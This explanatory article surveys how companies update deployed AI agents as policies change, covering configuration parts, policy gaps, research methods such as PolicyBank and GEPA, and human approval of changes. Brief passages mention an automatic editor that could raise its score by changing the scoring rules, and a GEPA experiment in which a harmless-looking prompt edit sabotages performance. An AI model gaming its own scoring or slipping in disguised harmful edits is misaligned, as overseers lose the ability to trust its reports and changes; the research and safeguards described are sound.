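# Updating deployed AI agents as business policies change: AI-proposed changes, testing and staged release

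## What does a company change when it updates a live AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by using software tools. The model reads a request, calls a tool such as a database lookup, reads the result and picks the next call, repeating this until it finishes the task or hands it to a person. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives nearly the same definition.

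Companies use AI agents to pay refunds, assess claims and check documents. The agents follow business policy, the company's written rules for what may be done in each case. When a retailer shortens its return window or an insurer stops covering a type of damage, the agent has to follow the new rule from a given date while it continues to serve customers. The company usually leaves the model unchanged and edits the material around it.

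### The parts of an agent configuration

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. The agent configuration is the part of the harness that shapes behaviour and that someone can edit. It consists of the prompt, procedures, tools, permissions, memory and settings.

*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the configuration into eight parts and keeps each as a file, so that any edit can be seen by comparing two versions line by line. The model receives four of them at every call: the system prompt (standing instructions on role and procedure), the guardrails (hard constraints, in words), the memory (facts carried over from earlier tasks) and the guidance on when to use each tool. A skill is a written procedure for one kind of task, which the agent loads only when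 it needs it. A script is a small program that does a calculation the model would otherwise reason through. A subagent is another model session that does a delegated piece of work and returns only the result. A plugin is code inside the tool loop that runs around each tool call, whatever the model has decided. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* adds the model's settings, such as which model handles which subtask and how random its answers are.

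The prompt probably accounts for only a fraction of an agent's behaviour. Xu and colleagues rewrote an agent's configuration while keeping the model's weights frozen, and raised its average score on WorkBuddy-Bench, a set of programming, web and office tasks, from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the skills from the improved version lowered the score by 5.3 points, removing the scripts lowered it by 3.7, and removing the prompt-related texts lowered it by only 1.5. None of these tasks involves handling refunds, where the order of importance may well differ. United Nations University researchers similarly conclude that an evaluator has to examine the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and recovery procedures.

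### Where a business rule can live

In conventional software, a refund rule is a condition in the program, but an agent's business rules are spread across several places. *AgenTest* (2026), which presents a method for finding business-logic errors in agents, looks for these rules in the system prompt, the tool definitions and unwritten knowledge of the trade.

The prompt is the obvious place for a policy rule, since the model reads it in every conversation. But Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the text they are given gets longer, and advises against filling a prompt with a long list of edge cases. Companies therefore tend to move detailed rules into skills, or into documents that the agent fetches when a question comes up.

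*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) includes a retail agent that fetches policies when it needs them. One of its tools takes an order number and gives the return policy for that order, and the agent's instructions forbid it to infer eligibility from a short summary when the tool can supply the rule. This keeps the rule in one place. A search index built in advance is less safe because it can keep returning an old copy of a document after someone has corrected the original.

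Memory is harder to inspect. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how stored experience misleads agents, includes scenarios in which an agent applies rules that nobody wrote. In one, the agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to parcels that the customer signed for. In another, it stretches a seven-day return right to cover used goods. These are constructed cases, so they show that memory can override a policy, but not how often it does.

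Finally, a rule can sit in program code that checks an action before it runs. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case in a simulated shop. A customer wants to return a tablet and have $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. She had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file. The agent agrees to the Mastercard refund anyway. When it then proposes the payment, the check blocks it and returns the reason. However, the agent has already promised the customer the refund, which a check on tool calls does not prevent.

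*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that such checks take a median of 0.19 milliseconds on the server with 32 agents running at once. In its customer-service experiments, the agents also kept the full policy in plain language, so each enforced rule existed in both words and code.

The written and coded versions of a policy can disagree from the start. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells a service that checks every tool request against coded rules before allowing it, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool. The written requirements allow only a user named John to process refunds and limit refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts *less than* 500. Because the service denies anything that no rule expressly permits, John cannot refund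 exactly $500, even though the written requirements allow it.

### Why firms edit the configuration instead of retraining

The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples so that the rule ends up in its weights. A manager can read the return window in a prompt or a skill and see which words changed since last week, but she can't do either with the weights.

Edits are also quick to make and undo. AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* recommends releasing prompts separately from application code so that a team can publish a new version, or return to the old one, within minutes. The software company Databricks also says instructions are often better than fine-tuning for policy updates, though it sells a product that works by storing instructions.

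There is some evidence that a configuration can still be useful after a company replaces the model it was written for. Xu and colleagues refined a configuration for Gemini 3.5 Flash, then gave it unchanged to three other models. All three improved on both the programming and the office tasks, but the gains varied widely. On programming, GLM-5 gained 17.3 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 0.3.

The model may fail to follow a written instruction, which is why the coded checks exist. Reverting a file restores the agent's earlier behaviour but does not recover a refund the agent has already paid.

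### A return window that changes on 1 March

Suppose a retailer's refund agent handles 20,000 conversations a day. On 1 March the return window falls from 30 days to 14, but orders placed before then keep their 30 days. An engineer replaces "30" with "14" in the system prompt and publishes the new version. If the retailer keeps the rule in all the places described above, the engineer still has most of the update to make.

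| Part of the configuration | Edit that the new rule needs | Result if only the prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Both windows, and the order date that separates them | A flat "14 days" leads the agent to refuse earlier orders |
| Returns skill | A step that reads the order date before choosing a window | The agent loads a 30-day procedure that contradicts its prompt |
| Help-centre article and search index | New text and a rebuilt index | The agent quotes 30 days to customers with new orders |
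| Tool that looks up return rules | A window that depends on the order date | The tool returns 30 days for every order |
| Memory | Removal or dating of notes on past approvals | Old approvals serve as precedents |
| Refund tool and the check before payment | The order date as an input, and a condition that uses it | Late refunds on new orders go through |

In AWS's basic form of the check, the last row requires a change to the tool's definition as well as a new number. A condition can refer only to the tool call's inputs and the user's identity, so the order date has to be one of those inputs for the check to apply the exception. If the model fills in the date, the check will use that date even if it is wrong.

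Some of these errors take time to appear. Suppose that the refund window runs from the day of the order. If the agent applies 14 days to every order, then from 1 March it wrongly refuses customers whose earlier orders are 15 to 30 days old. If one conversation in a hundred concerns such an order, that is 200 wrong refusals on the first day. The 14-day rule becomes correct for every order on 31 March, because the window for the last of the earlier orders closes on 30 March. If 30 days is left somewhere in the configuration, the agent makes no wrong refunds for the first two weeks, since no order placed on or after 1 March is more than 14 days old until 16 March, though it may be promising customers 30 days in the meantime. A team that checked refund decisions closely only for the first week would catch the wrong refusals but miss the wrong refunds.

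The test cases need the same revision, although they are not part of the configuration. If the answer key still lists 30 days, the grader (the program, person or model that scores the agent's work) will mark a correct refusal as a failure.

Retailers can shorten the list, for instance by storing the window in the lookup tool and having the prompt and the skill refer to it. They also need someone to notice that the list exists. AWS's *Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* warns that agents end up following outdated rules when nobody updates them to match changes elsewhere in the organisation. It recommends mapping business processes to agents and automatically notifying an agent's owner whenever a process changes. For the refund agent, the map would have to list the places in the table as well as the agent's name.

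### The update cycle

An update begins with an announced rule change or a failure, such as an agent repeating a mistake on damaged-item claims weeks after a human colleague corrected it. A person or a second model then drafts a candidate, a new version of the configuration that is not yet live. The team tests the candidate against the incumbent, the version now serving users, on cases with known right answers. Someone with authority over the policy approves the candidate or sends it back. The approved version first serves a small share of customers, 5 to 10% of traffic in AWS's *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*. Meanwhile, the team monitors refunds, complaints and hand-offs to staff for signs that the new version does worse. If it does, a rollback restores an earlier version that the team has marked as sound. AWS's target for a rollback is under five minutes.

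AWS has turned much of this into a product. AWS's *How it works* describes a service that reads records of past conversations, finds patterns of failure, and returns a rewritten system prompt or set of tool descriptions with an explanation of the changes. The customer can store the result as a configuration bundle, a numbered snapshot that nobody can alter, and then split live traffic between the old and new versions to see which scores better. For the retailer, this covers only part of the job, because the service would not update the skill, the memory, the help-centre article or the payment check. A person would also have to supply any rule that has not yet taken effect, since past conversations would contain no trace of it.

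AWS recommends recording a named owner, purpose, expected behaviour and evaluation criteria for every prompt. Under its guidance, each prompt moves through draft, review, active and archived stages, and software blocks the move to the next stage until the required tests and approvals are in. AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* ranks organisations on five levels of maturity. At the lowest, prompts are in application code, and staff edit them by hand and have no earlier version to restore. The third level has approval gates and automated evaluation, the fourth adds staged release, and the fifth has automatic rollback. This is a supplier's account of good practice, and it describes services that AWS sells. It gives no figure to support its claim that most organisations apply none of these practices to prompts.

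### Proposing a change and making one

When a model drafts an update, a person may or may not review it before it goes live. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026) says that every recommendation needs the customer's approval before it ships. Mukesh Bansal, chief executive of the vendor NuPlay AI, argues in the Hindustan Times that no proposed change should go live without human validation, particularly in claims, underwriting and credit.

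Xu and colleagues built a system in which an editing model rewrites the configuration for the task at hand, runs the variants, compares what they did and adopts one, without a person or an answer key. Average scores rose on all three benchmarks they used. But in one of the nine cases they examined where the result got worse, the system chose an output that later scored 55 over another that scored 95. On a benchmark, such a mistake only lowers the average, but a refund agent would have acted on it.

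Some designs limit what an automatic editor can change. *HERA* (2026) lets the editor rewrite prompts, skills, memory and control logic, but not the task specifications or the scoring rules. The editor therefore can't improve the score in the easiest way, by changing how it is calculated.

In practice, the line between proposing a change and making one is less clear than vendors' descriptions suggest. An agent that writes its own memory notes alters its configuration with every conversation, even in a company where each prompt edit needs a signature. Approval schemes also have gaps. One set of AWS risk tiers requires only automated checks for minor wording changes that cannot materially alter behaviour, but somebody has to decide which changes qualify. Replacing "30" with "14" could pass as minor because it alters only two characters. AWS's change-management guidance would treat the same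 edit more strictly because it also classifies each change by its effect on the business.

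## Why do agents break the rules after a policy changes?

On 12 March the retailer's refund agent turns away a customer who ordered on 20 February. The order is 20 days old, but it predates the change, so the customer is entitled to 30 days. The agent's instructions may have given both return windows and the agent applied the wrong one, or they may have given only the 14-day window and the agent followed them correctly. The customer gets the same refusal in both cases, but the two causes need different repairs.

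*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In an execution failure, the agent breaks the written rule. In what the paper calls an alignment failure, the agent follows the written rule, but the rule is wrong or incomplete. "Specification failure" is a plainer name, because the fault is in the text. Rewording a prompt may fix an execution failure, but it can't fix a specification failure until someone works out what the rule should have been.

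### What counts as a policy gap

Choi and colleagues treat a policy as a function. It takes a situation σ and a proposed action a, such as a refund, and returns "permit" or "deny". Every agent works under two such functions. The specified policy, π_spec, is what the documents and prompts allow. The required policy, π_req, is what the organisation actually wants. The policy gap is the set of cases in which they disagree:

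Gap(π_spec, π_req) = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

For the customer above, σ is a 20-day-old order from February and a is the refund. If the instructions contain a flat "14 days", π_spec denies the refund and π_req permits it, so the case is in the gap. A rule change creates a gap whenever the company's requirement changes before its instructions do. If nobody had edited the instructions on 1 March, the gap would have contained late refunds on new orders instead.

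The paper sorts gaps into three kinds, with examples from a simulated airline and a simulated shop.

| Kind of gap | Written rule | What the organisation is taken to want |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope: the agent reads examples as a complete list | Travel insurance gives a full refund if the customer cancels for health or weather reasons | Insurance also covers other reasons, such as a work conflict |
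| Missing exception | A customer may exchange an item only for a different option of the same product | A customer whose chair arrived broken may have an identical chair |
| False dependency: the text ties together two things that are independent | The agent may offer $50 per passenger to a customer who complains of a delay and wants to change or cancel | An eligible customer gets the $50 whether or not she changes the booking |

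### Clear rules that agents still break

Even unambiguous rules can be hard to apply when their conditions are nested. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated artificial policies from templates to control the depth of nesting. On policies with five types of task, the open model Qwen-3-32B completed 82% of requests with one level of if-then logic and 53% with three. On policies with twelve types of task, its completion rate fell from 71% to 11%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older commercial model, fell from 75% to 6% on the five-task policies.

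The policies are abstract arithmetic on made-up customer attributes, and newer models would probably score higher. The direction of the result still matters to the retailer, because a policy change can make a rule more nested. "Returns within 30 days" is a flat rule. Changing it to "Within 14 days, unless the order predates 1 March, in which case 30" adds a level of nesting, and a product category with its own window would add another.

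In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, as a customer-service agent and had the same model diagnose its failed conversations. In 44% of failed conversations, the agent had read clear guidance and not followed it. In the other 56%, the guidance was missing, unclear or in a document the agent never opened.

The 56% should not be read as the share of specification failures. A program had computed the correct answers from the policy itself, so the written and required policies should have matched. "Missing" guidance probably meant a step that a small model needed spelled out. Failing to open the right document is also an execution failure. And a 12-billion-parameter model can't reliably judge its own mistakes, so the researchers added programmatic checks around it.

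The same experiment shows that rearranging a policy can cause failures even when the wording stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues moved the airline policy out of the system prompt and split it, word for word, into skills, the success rate fell by 11.5 percentage points because the split separated clauses that depended on one another. A later round of added rules repaired the damage. A company that splits its prompt into skills on the day a new rule takes effect may therefore find it hard to tell which edit caused a problem.

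### Rules in the weights and rules in the prompt

Fine-tuning a policy into the model's weights is attractive because it lowers running costs. Liu and colleagues cut input length by up to 97.3% by removing the policy from the prompt. They compared two training methods. The plain method fine-tunes the model on worked solutions. Their own method first trains the model on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it and simulated cases, then adds the worked solutions.

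As long as the policy stayed the same, trained models came fairly close to matching an untrained model with the policy in its prompt. On policies with three levels of nesting, the untrained Qwen-3-32B succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 47% after the fuller training method and 36% after plain fine-tuning on 30,000 examples.

Two tests changed the policy after training. In the override test, the prompt specified which parts of the learned policy had changed. Plain fine-tuning scored 0% at every training size, while the fuller method scored 9% after training on 1,000 examples and 25% after 30,000. In the substitution test, the prompt contained a complete new policy. Plain fine-tuning never exceeded 2%, and the fuller method scored between 5% and 8%.

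Substitution is the more worrying result because the trained model was given all the new rules, as an untrained model would be, and still failed more than nine times in ten. Under the fuller method, the model's score on questions about the policy fell from 0.59 to 0.13, on a scale of 0 to 1, as the number of worked examples grew, which offers a clue to the cause. Liu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on solutions teaches the model to reproduce them without teaching it the rules.

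These results come from single runs on one model with artificial policies. The paper also gives the same 53% for prompting in all three tests, so that figure may be a general baseline rather than a separate measurement with an amended prompt. Even so, the difference between 53% and 25% is large, and it supports keeping a rule in text if it is likely to change.

Training may still help an agent apply written rules reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested written rules and trained weights separately and together. On airline tasks that the original agent had never solved, adding rules raised success to 27%, compared with 5% for training alone. On tasks that it had always solved, the trained model still solved 95–99%, while the untrained model with the added rules fell to 87–93%. Training with the rules provided did not store their content in the weights. When the researchers removed the rules,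 the trained model was barely better than before training at working out airline fees and prices.

This division is convenient for a company whose fees change, because the amounts stay in an editable file while the training helps the agent use them more consistently. But the experiment never changed the policy, so it does not show whether the trained habits would interfere with applying a new fee.

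### Teaching an agent what the policy left out

An agent that follows every written rule will still fail where a rule is wrong. Choi and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from corrections how the written rules differ from the correct ones. They started from tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. One model plays the customer, and the agent being tested answers under a written policy, using tools that read and change a database. A grader compares the outcome with an answer key.

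Earlier audits had found tasks whose answer key contradicted the policy document. The usual fix is to correct the key, but Choi and colleagues kept both, treating the document as π_spec and the key as π_req. Among the tasks that four leading models consistently failed, they traced ten to four gaps, three at the airline and one at the shop.

For each of the ten, they wrote three "sister tasks", new cases that involve the same gap, for a total of 21 for the airline and 9 for the shop. The first strips the original down to the disputed point, the second changes the customer or the product, and the third adds complications. In the first version of one set, a customer complains about a delay and declines to change her booking. In the second, a different customer, a silver member travelling with two others, does the same. In the third, the customer has also forgotten her reservation number and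 misstates how many people are travelling. An agent that follows the written compensation rule fails all three, however well it uses the tools.

The agent attempted each original task, then immediately its sister tasks. After each task, the system received a pass or fail result and a sentence on what the agent should have done, as a trusted developer might provide before launch. A second model used this feedback to add or revise an entry in a memory store. Each entry covers one use of one tool and states when it applies, what to verify and who is eligible. The agent looked up entries during later conversations.

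The table gives the share of sister tasks that each method solved on a single attempt.

| Method | Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | Shop, Gemini 3 Pro | Shop, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 30% | 31% | 47% |
| Synapse (stores past successes) | 2% | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| Agent Workflow Memory (turns successes into plans) | 1% | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| ReasoningBank (draws lessons from successes and failures) | 23% | 45% | 64% | 45% |
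| PolicyBank | 74% | 72% | 83% | 78% |

According to the paper's summary, existing memory methods achieve near-zero success on policy gaps. In the table, that holds only for Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory with Gemini at the airline. Both methods do poorly because they learn only from successes, and an agent that follows a faulty rule has few of them.

The paper's headline figure, that PolicyBank "closes up to 82% of the gap toward a human oracle", comes from the same column. The oracle is an agent given the researchers' corrected wording of each rule, and it solved 90% of the airline sister tasks. PolicyBank raised the score from 1% to 74%, which is 73 of the 89 points separating the original score from the oracle's, or 82%. The paper also reports how often the agent solves a task on all four attempts, which is closer to what a company needs from a refund agent. On that measure, PolicyBank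 reached 48% and the oracle 87%, so PolicyBank closed about 55% of the gap.

Most of the improvement depended on the written explanation. When given only a pass or fail result, the agent solved 31% of the sister tasks on one attempt and none of them on all four attempts. So the method needs a person who already knows the required policy and points out whenever the agent departs from it. It saves that person the work of finding and rewriting the faulty clause.

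The test is small, with thirty tasks built on four gaps. The repeated runs show how consistently the agent handles these gaps, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle others. In all four, the written policy is too strict, and the agent has to learn to allow something. The test doesn't cover the opposite case, which the retailer also has to worry about, where a leftover "30 days" permits refunds it no longer wants to pay. The model that writes the memory entries also gets hints from its prompt, which lists common patterns of policy gap. One of the listed examples, insurance that covers cancellation only for specific reasons, is among the four gaps tested.

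Corrections can also go too far. After feedback on one insurance case, the system broadened its entry so much that the agent later cancelled a trip for a customer who was not eligible. Further feedback narrowed the entry to cover only unforeseen reasons. On a live service, the airline would have paid for the mistake before anyone could correct it. The right boundary is also unclear, because the researchers' corrected wording accepts any reason the customer states.

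### How much "agent error" is ambiguity in the policy?

The definition of a policy gap assumes that the written policy gives one answer in every case. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, argues that the policy often gives two in tau2-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. Cao calls a passage a loophole if a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text. For example, the delay rule lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". One reader will think the agent must change or cancel the reservation before offering a certificate, while another will think the rule only describes when the question usually comes up.

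Cao first checked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses and relied on anything unstated, and found 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the shop's. Cao then examined records of four attempts at every task by each of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. The outcome depended on a loophole in seven of the 50 airline tasks. It did not in any of the 114 shop tasks, because the shop's software blocks the disputed actions whatever the agent decides.

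The three models succeeded in 37% of their attempts at the seven tasks and 51% of their attempts at the rest. GPT-5, the strongest model, had the largest gap, succeeding in 32.1% of its attempts at the seven tasks and 64.5% at the rest. The other two models each scored about five points lower on the seven tasks. In one attempt, GPT-5 read the delay rule strictly, changed the customer's flights to satisfy it, and then issued a certificate for the amount in the answer key. It scored zero because the key assumed the flights had not changed.

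Cao's counts allow a rough estimate of how much error this explains. The models failed 305 airline attempts in total, 53 of them (17%) on the seven loophole tasks. That overstates the effect of ambiguity, because some of these failures had ordinary causes. For instance, all four of Kimi's attempts at one compensation task ended before it reached the decision. If the models had done as well on the seven tasks as on the others, they would have failed about 12 fewer times, or 4% of all failures. For GPT-5, the two figures are 24% and 11%. However, the benchmark's tasks involve only five of the 15 airline loopholes, and a company with many more customers would run into others.

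By these numbers, the agent is still responsible for most of the measured error. But PolicyBank's test relies on the disputed cases. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, revised it in March 2026. According to Cao, the revision removed the certificate from the answers to two of the three tasks behind the compensation gap. It also reversed the answer to a task about switching between two New York airports, which is the only task behind another of PolicyBank's gaps. Those two gaps account for 12 of the 21 airline sister tasks.

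Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a page about the original airline tasks, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults in grading or specification. Princeton also offers a cleaned set of 26, which excludes tasks whose answer keys contradict the policy, for example by issuing certificates without the required preconditions. Choi and colleagues blamed the policy for such conflicts, Princeton blamed the answer keys, and Cao read the policy text as supporting both interpretations. PolicyBank showed that an agent can absorb a correction, but its test could not have caught a mistaken correction.

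Real policies also contain ambiguities. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) built 40 return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's published return policy, such as what counts as "unused condition". It gave each request to four models, with ten different simulated customers. The models reached different outcomes on identical cases, and each agreed with itself more often than with the others. Two people who marked the defensible outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially. Extraverted and neurotic customers got more favourable outcomes than agreeable ones.

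Borkakoty and colleagues chose these cases because they were ambiguous, so the results do not show how often ambiguity arises in ordinary returns. But the results suggest that a retailer that replaces its model could change how it treats "unused" goods without changing the policy's wording.

### Correcting the policy instead of the agent

If a policy's text supports two answers, editing the agent settles the question only for the cases somebody has noticed. By Cao's count, Sierra's revision of the benchmark changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the wording of the airline policy unchanged. Two of those tasks involve basic-economy tickets, on which a customer may change the cabin but not the flights. The policy does not say whether she may change the flights if she upgrades the cabin first. In the revised benchmark, upgrading first is correct in one task, where the simulated customer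 asks for it, and wrong in the other, where she refuses any upgrade. The policy still does not tell an agent what to do when a customer has neither asked for this nor refused an upgrade.

Cao proposes adding one sentence that would forbid the agent from suggesting an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. This would settle both tasks and any later ones like them.

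Companies also patch cases one at a time when they add a line to the prompt after each complaint. PolicyBank is more organized, but it too leaves the policy document unchanged, so the agent's memory would hold the corrected rule while human staff kept working from the faulty one. Zhang and colleagues instead begin their agent's added rules with a statement that the policy prevails in any conflict. This keeps the agent from rewriting company policy, but it also prevents added rules from correcting a faulty policy, and a check in program code would only enforce the faulty rule more reliably.

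Zhang and colleagues have the diagnosing model consider whether following any sentence in the policy or its added rules would have prevented the failure. A company could ask a person the same question. If there is such a sentence and the agent read it, the agent needs fixing. If there isn't, or if two people who know the returns business interpret the sentence differently, the case should go to whoever owns the policy.

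Suppose a customer orders a jacket on 25 February, exchanges it for a larger size on 5 March and asks to return the replacement on 20 March. If the replacement belongs to the original order, she has until 27 March. If it counts as a new order, her 14 days ran out on 19 March. The new rule covers orders placed before and after 1 March but does not specify how to treat exchanges. An engineer would need only a few minutes to make the agent give either answer, but the person responsible for returns should decide which one it gives.

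## How does a model turn a rule change or a failure into a proposed update?

Once the person responsible for returns has settled the rule, someone has to write it into the agent's configuration. If the company has announced a new rule, the drafting model mostly has to put the existing text in the right places. When the agent instead fails, as when it refuses the February customer on 12 March, the retailer has only a transcript and a wrong outcome, and the model has to work out which instruction was at fault. Most of the methods below start from failures. They differ in which part of the configuration the model edits and in how they stop bad drafts.

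### Rewriting a prompt from failed runs

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that improves prompts by trial and error while the model's weights stay fixed. It needs example tasks, a program that scores the answers and, ideally, written feedback that explains each score. GEPA learns from one part of the examples and uses the rest to decide which prompts are worth keeping. It then repeats these steps:

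1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the original.
2. It runs the system with that prompt on a small batch of examples and records the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
3. A model reads the prompt, the records, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the same batch again with the new version, and discards it unless the average score has risen.
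5. If the new version survives, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the examples set aside for selection.

When the budget of runs is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection examples.

The choice in step 1 matters because a search that always builds on the top-scoring prompt tends to use up its attempts on small variations of one idea. GEPA instead records the best score that any prompt has reached on each selection example. It keeps the prompts that achieved at least one of these best scores, drops those that another prompt beats overall, and picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts with more best scores. A prompt that handles damaged goods well but exchanges badly can therefore stay in the pool long enough to be built on. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this approach averaged 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always building on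 the best prompt and 48.8 for the original prompts.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA, a prompt optimiser, on six benchmarks covering question answering, fact checking, mathematics, instruction following and privacy. GEPA raised Qwen's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 runs per benchmark on average. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 after 24,000 runs per benchmark, though it scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics, by 38 to 32. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, reached 58.7. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen also improved GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points when reused unchanged.

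The tests in steps 4 and 5 do not guarantee an improvement. One variant of GEPA, which merges prompts from different branches of the search, lowered Qwen's instruction-following score from 36.9 with the original prompt to 28.2. The merged prompt had done well on the examples used to select it but did worse on new ones.

None of the six benchmarks involves an agent that serves customers under a company policy, so any application to refunds is a guess. For the February customer, the method would need feedback that explains the error. Feedback such as "this order predates 1 March, so 30 days apply" gives the model the missing rule. If the feedback is only a score of zero, the model may infer that every 20-day-old order qualifies for a refund and record that as the rule. PolicyBank also depended on written explanations. The retailer would also have to update its answer key first, or the search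 would reject the new rule.

The resulting prompts can be hard to review. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, a one-sentence prompt grew into a long document with headings, strategies and a sample query about the population of Madeira. A returns manager reviewing such a prompt would have to separate company policy from details the model had picked up from particular cases.

A harmful edit may look harmless. The researchers reversed the scoring so that the search favoured prompts that made the model fail, while still requiring each prompt to describe the task correctly. The winning prompt added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, to an ordinary instruction. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics test fell from 76% to 10%.

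### Learning rules from experts' decisions

Experts at companies often apply rules that nobody has written down. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such rules at a large Chinese parcel carrier, where auditors decide who is liable for damaged parcels. For each disputed parcel, the AI agent approves or rejects the claim and assigns a category.

The researchers recorded two expert auditors working on 555 cases. One model used the recordings to write down what the auditors had looked up and decided, and another condensed those notes into written rules. The first version of the rules didn't improve accuracy. On 111 cases, five models averaged 69.2% with the rules and 70.3% without them.

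The improvement came from repeatedly finding and correcting errors. The agent applies the rules to a batch of cases, and a person or a model compares its decisions with the auditors'. Each error gets one of three labels: no rule covers the case, a rule gives the wrong answer, or two rules conflict. The person or model then groups errors that share a cause and writes one patch per group, because each extra patch could break something.

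In the fifth round, accuracy on the batch fell from 90% to 70%. The six errors had two causes. One was a rule, added two rounds earlier, that rejected any case showing a particular liability code. The rule failed because the carrier's software displays the current code, which a reviewer may have assigned only moments before. Under the repaired rule, the agent was to go by what the reviewer had written. After eight rounds, the five models averaged 78.9% accuracy, but this was measured on the same 111 cases that had guided the repairs.

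Zha and colleagues then automated the loop. Claude Opus 4.6 applies the rules, and Kimi-K2.5 diagnoses the errors and writes the patches. A program rejects any patch that names a nonexistent file or misquotes the passage it wants to change. In one run, 11 of 35 first attempts failed this test. A second test reruns the previous round's 15 cases and discards the new patches if accuracy drops by more than 2%. With 15 cases, one additional error lowers accuracy by 6.7 points, so the patches are discarded after any net increase in errors. The paper is inconsistent about whether the deployed version keeps this test on. Eight rounds take two to three hours and cost $5–10, compared with about 70 hours of expert time for the manual version.

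For the carrier's production system, by contrast, a human curator wrote the rules over 22 days as 1,193 lines of Python code, about 600 of which make the decisions. The code makes no model calls. When at least five errors share a cause, the team starts another round, which usually changes one or two rules. The table gives the system's accuracy on three sets of cases with known answers, alongside the baselines the researchers reported.

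| Method | Development cases (993) | Held-out cases (1,462) | Recent week (894) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | 74.6% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus, no rules | 43.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus with the refined rules as a prompt | 69.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Earlier model-only system | 72.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Curator's Python rules | 79.6% | 77.3% | 76.8% |

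The code beats the earlier model-only system by about 7 points, but only on the cases used to develop it. On the held-out cases, it is 0.7 points better than approving everything, which is within the margin of error, though it does catch 29% of the claims that should fail. The curator wrote some rules in response to the recent week, so that week is not a clean test either. The auditors who supplied the right answers had seen the agent's recommendation first, which Zha and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the scores.

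On a separate set of 139 cases, Claude Opus did best without rules, scoring 82.7%. It scored 80.6% with the automatically refined rules, averaged over three runs, and 77.2% with the rules refined by experts. The Python system scored 74.1%. Oddly, the same model without rules scored 43.8% on another sample in this work. Differences in the prompts or case data are a likely reason, so neither figure is a reliable baseline.

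In the production results, then, a person edited the code after seeing errors grouped by cause. The evidence for having a model draft the edits is the 139-case comparison, in which the model roughly matched the experts at a small fraction of the price. The model's rules also raised Opus's accuracy in choosing the right category from 37% to 50%.

People also draft bad updates. A practitioner replaced the 62 refined rules with a four-rule decision tree without testing it against past cases, and average accuracy fell to 66.8%, lower than with no rules.

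A patch can also apply too broadly. The researchers tried their method, with people doing the refinement, on legal questions about hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. The first round raised Opus's score on standard hearsay from 74% to 95%. But its score on statements offered for some other purpose fell from 93% to 50%, because the new rule treated those as hearsay too. A second round fixed this. The final scores are weaker evidence than they appear, since the first round drew partly on errors from the held-out set. Still, the retailer should expect the same pattern. A patch written after several wrong refusals of February orders could easily lead the agent to offer 30 days on March orders.

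### Correcting the output of an untouched agent

In *AGENT GYM* (2026), Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google Cloud correct an agent's output without changing the agent. Their example agent processes invoices. Each correction rule lists conditions on the agent's output, such as a supplier's name or an amount above some limit, which a program checks without using a model. If every condition holds, the rule sets a field to a fixed value, has a model fill in certain fields, or has a model continue a case that the agent abandoned too early.

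To create a rule, an expert opens a case and describes in ordinary language what the agent should have done. A model reads this comment together with the case, the existing correction rules and the company's written rules, and proposes a new correction rule. A program then puts the proposal through what the researchers call a safety loop:

1. It checks that the rule has a valid format.
2. It checks that the trigger matches the case the expert complained about. If not, the model loosens the conditions.
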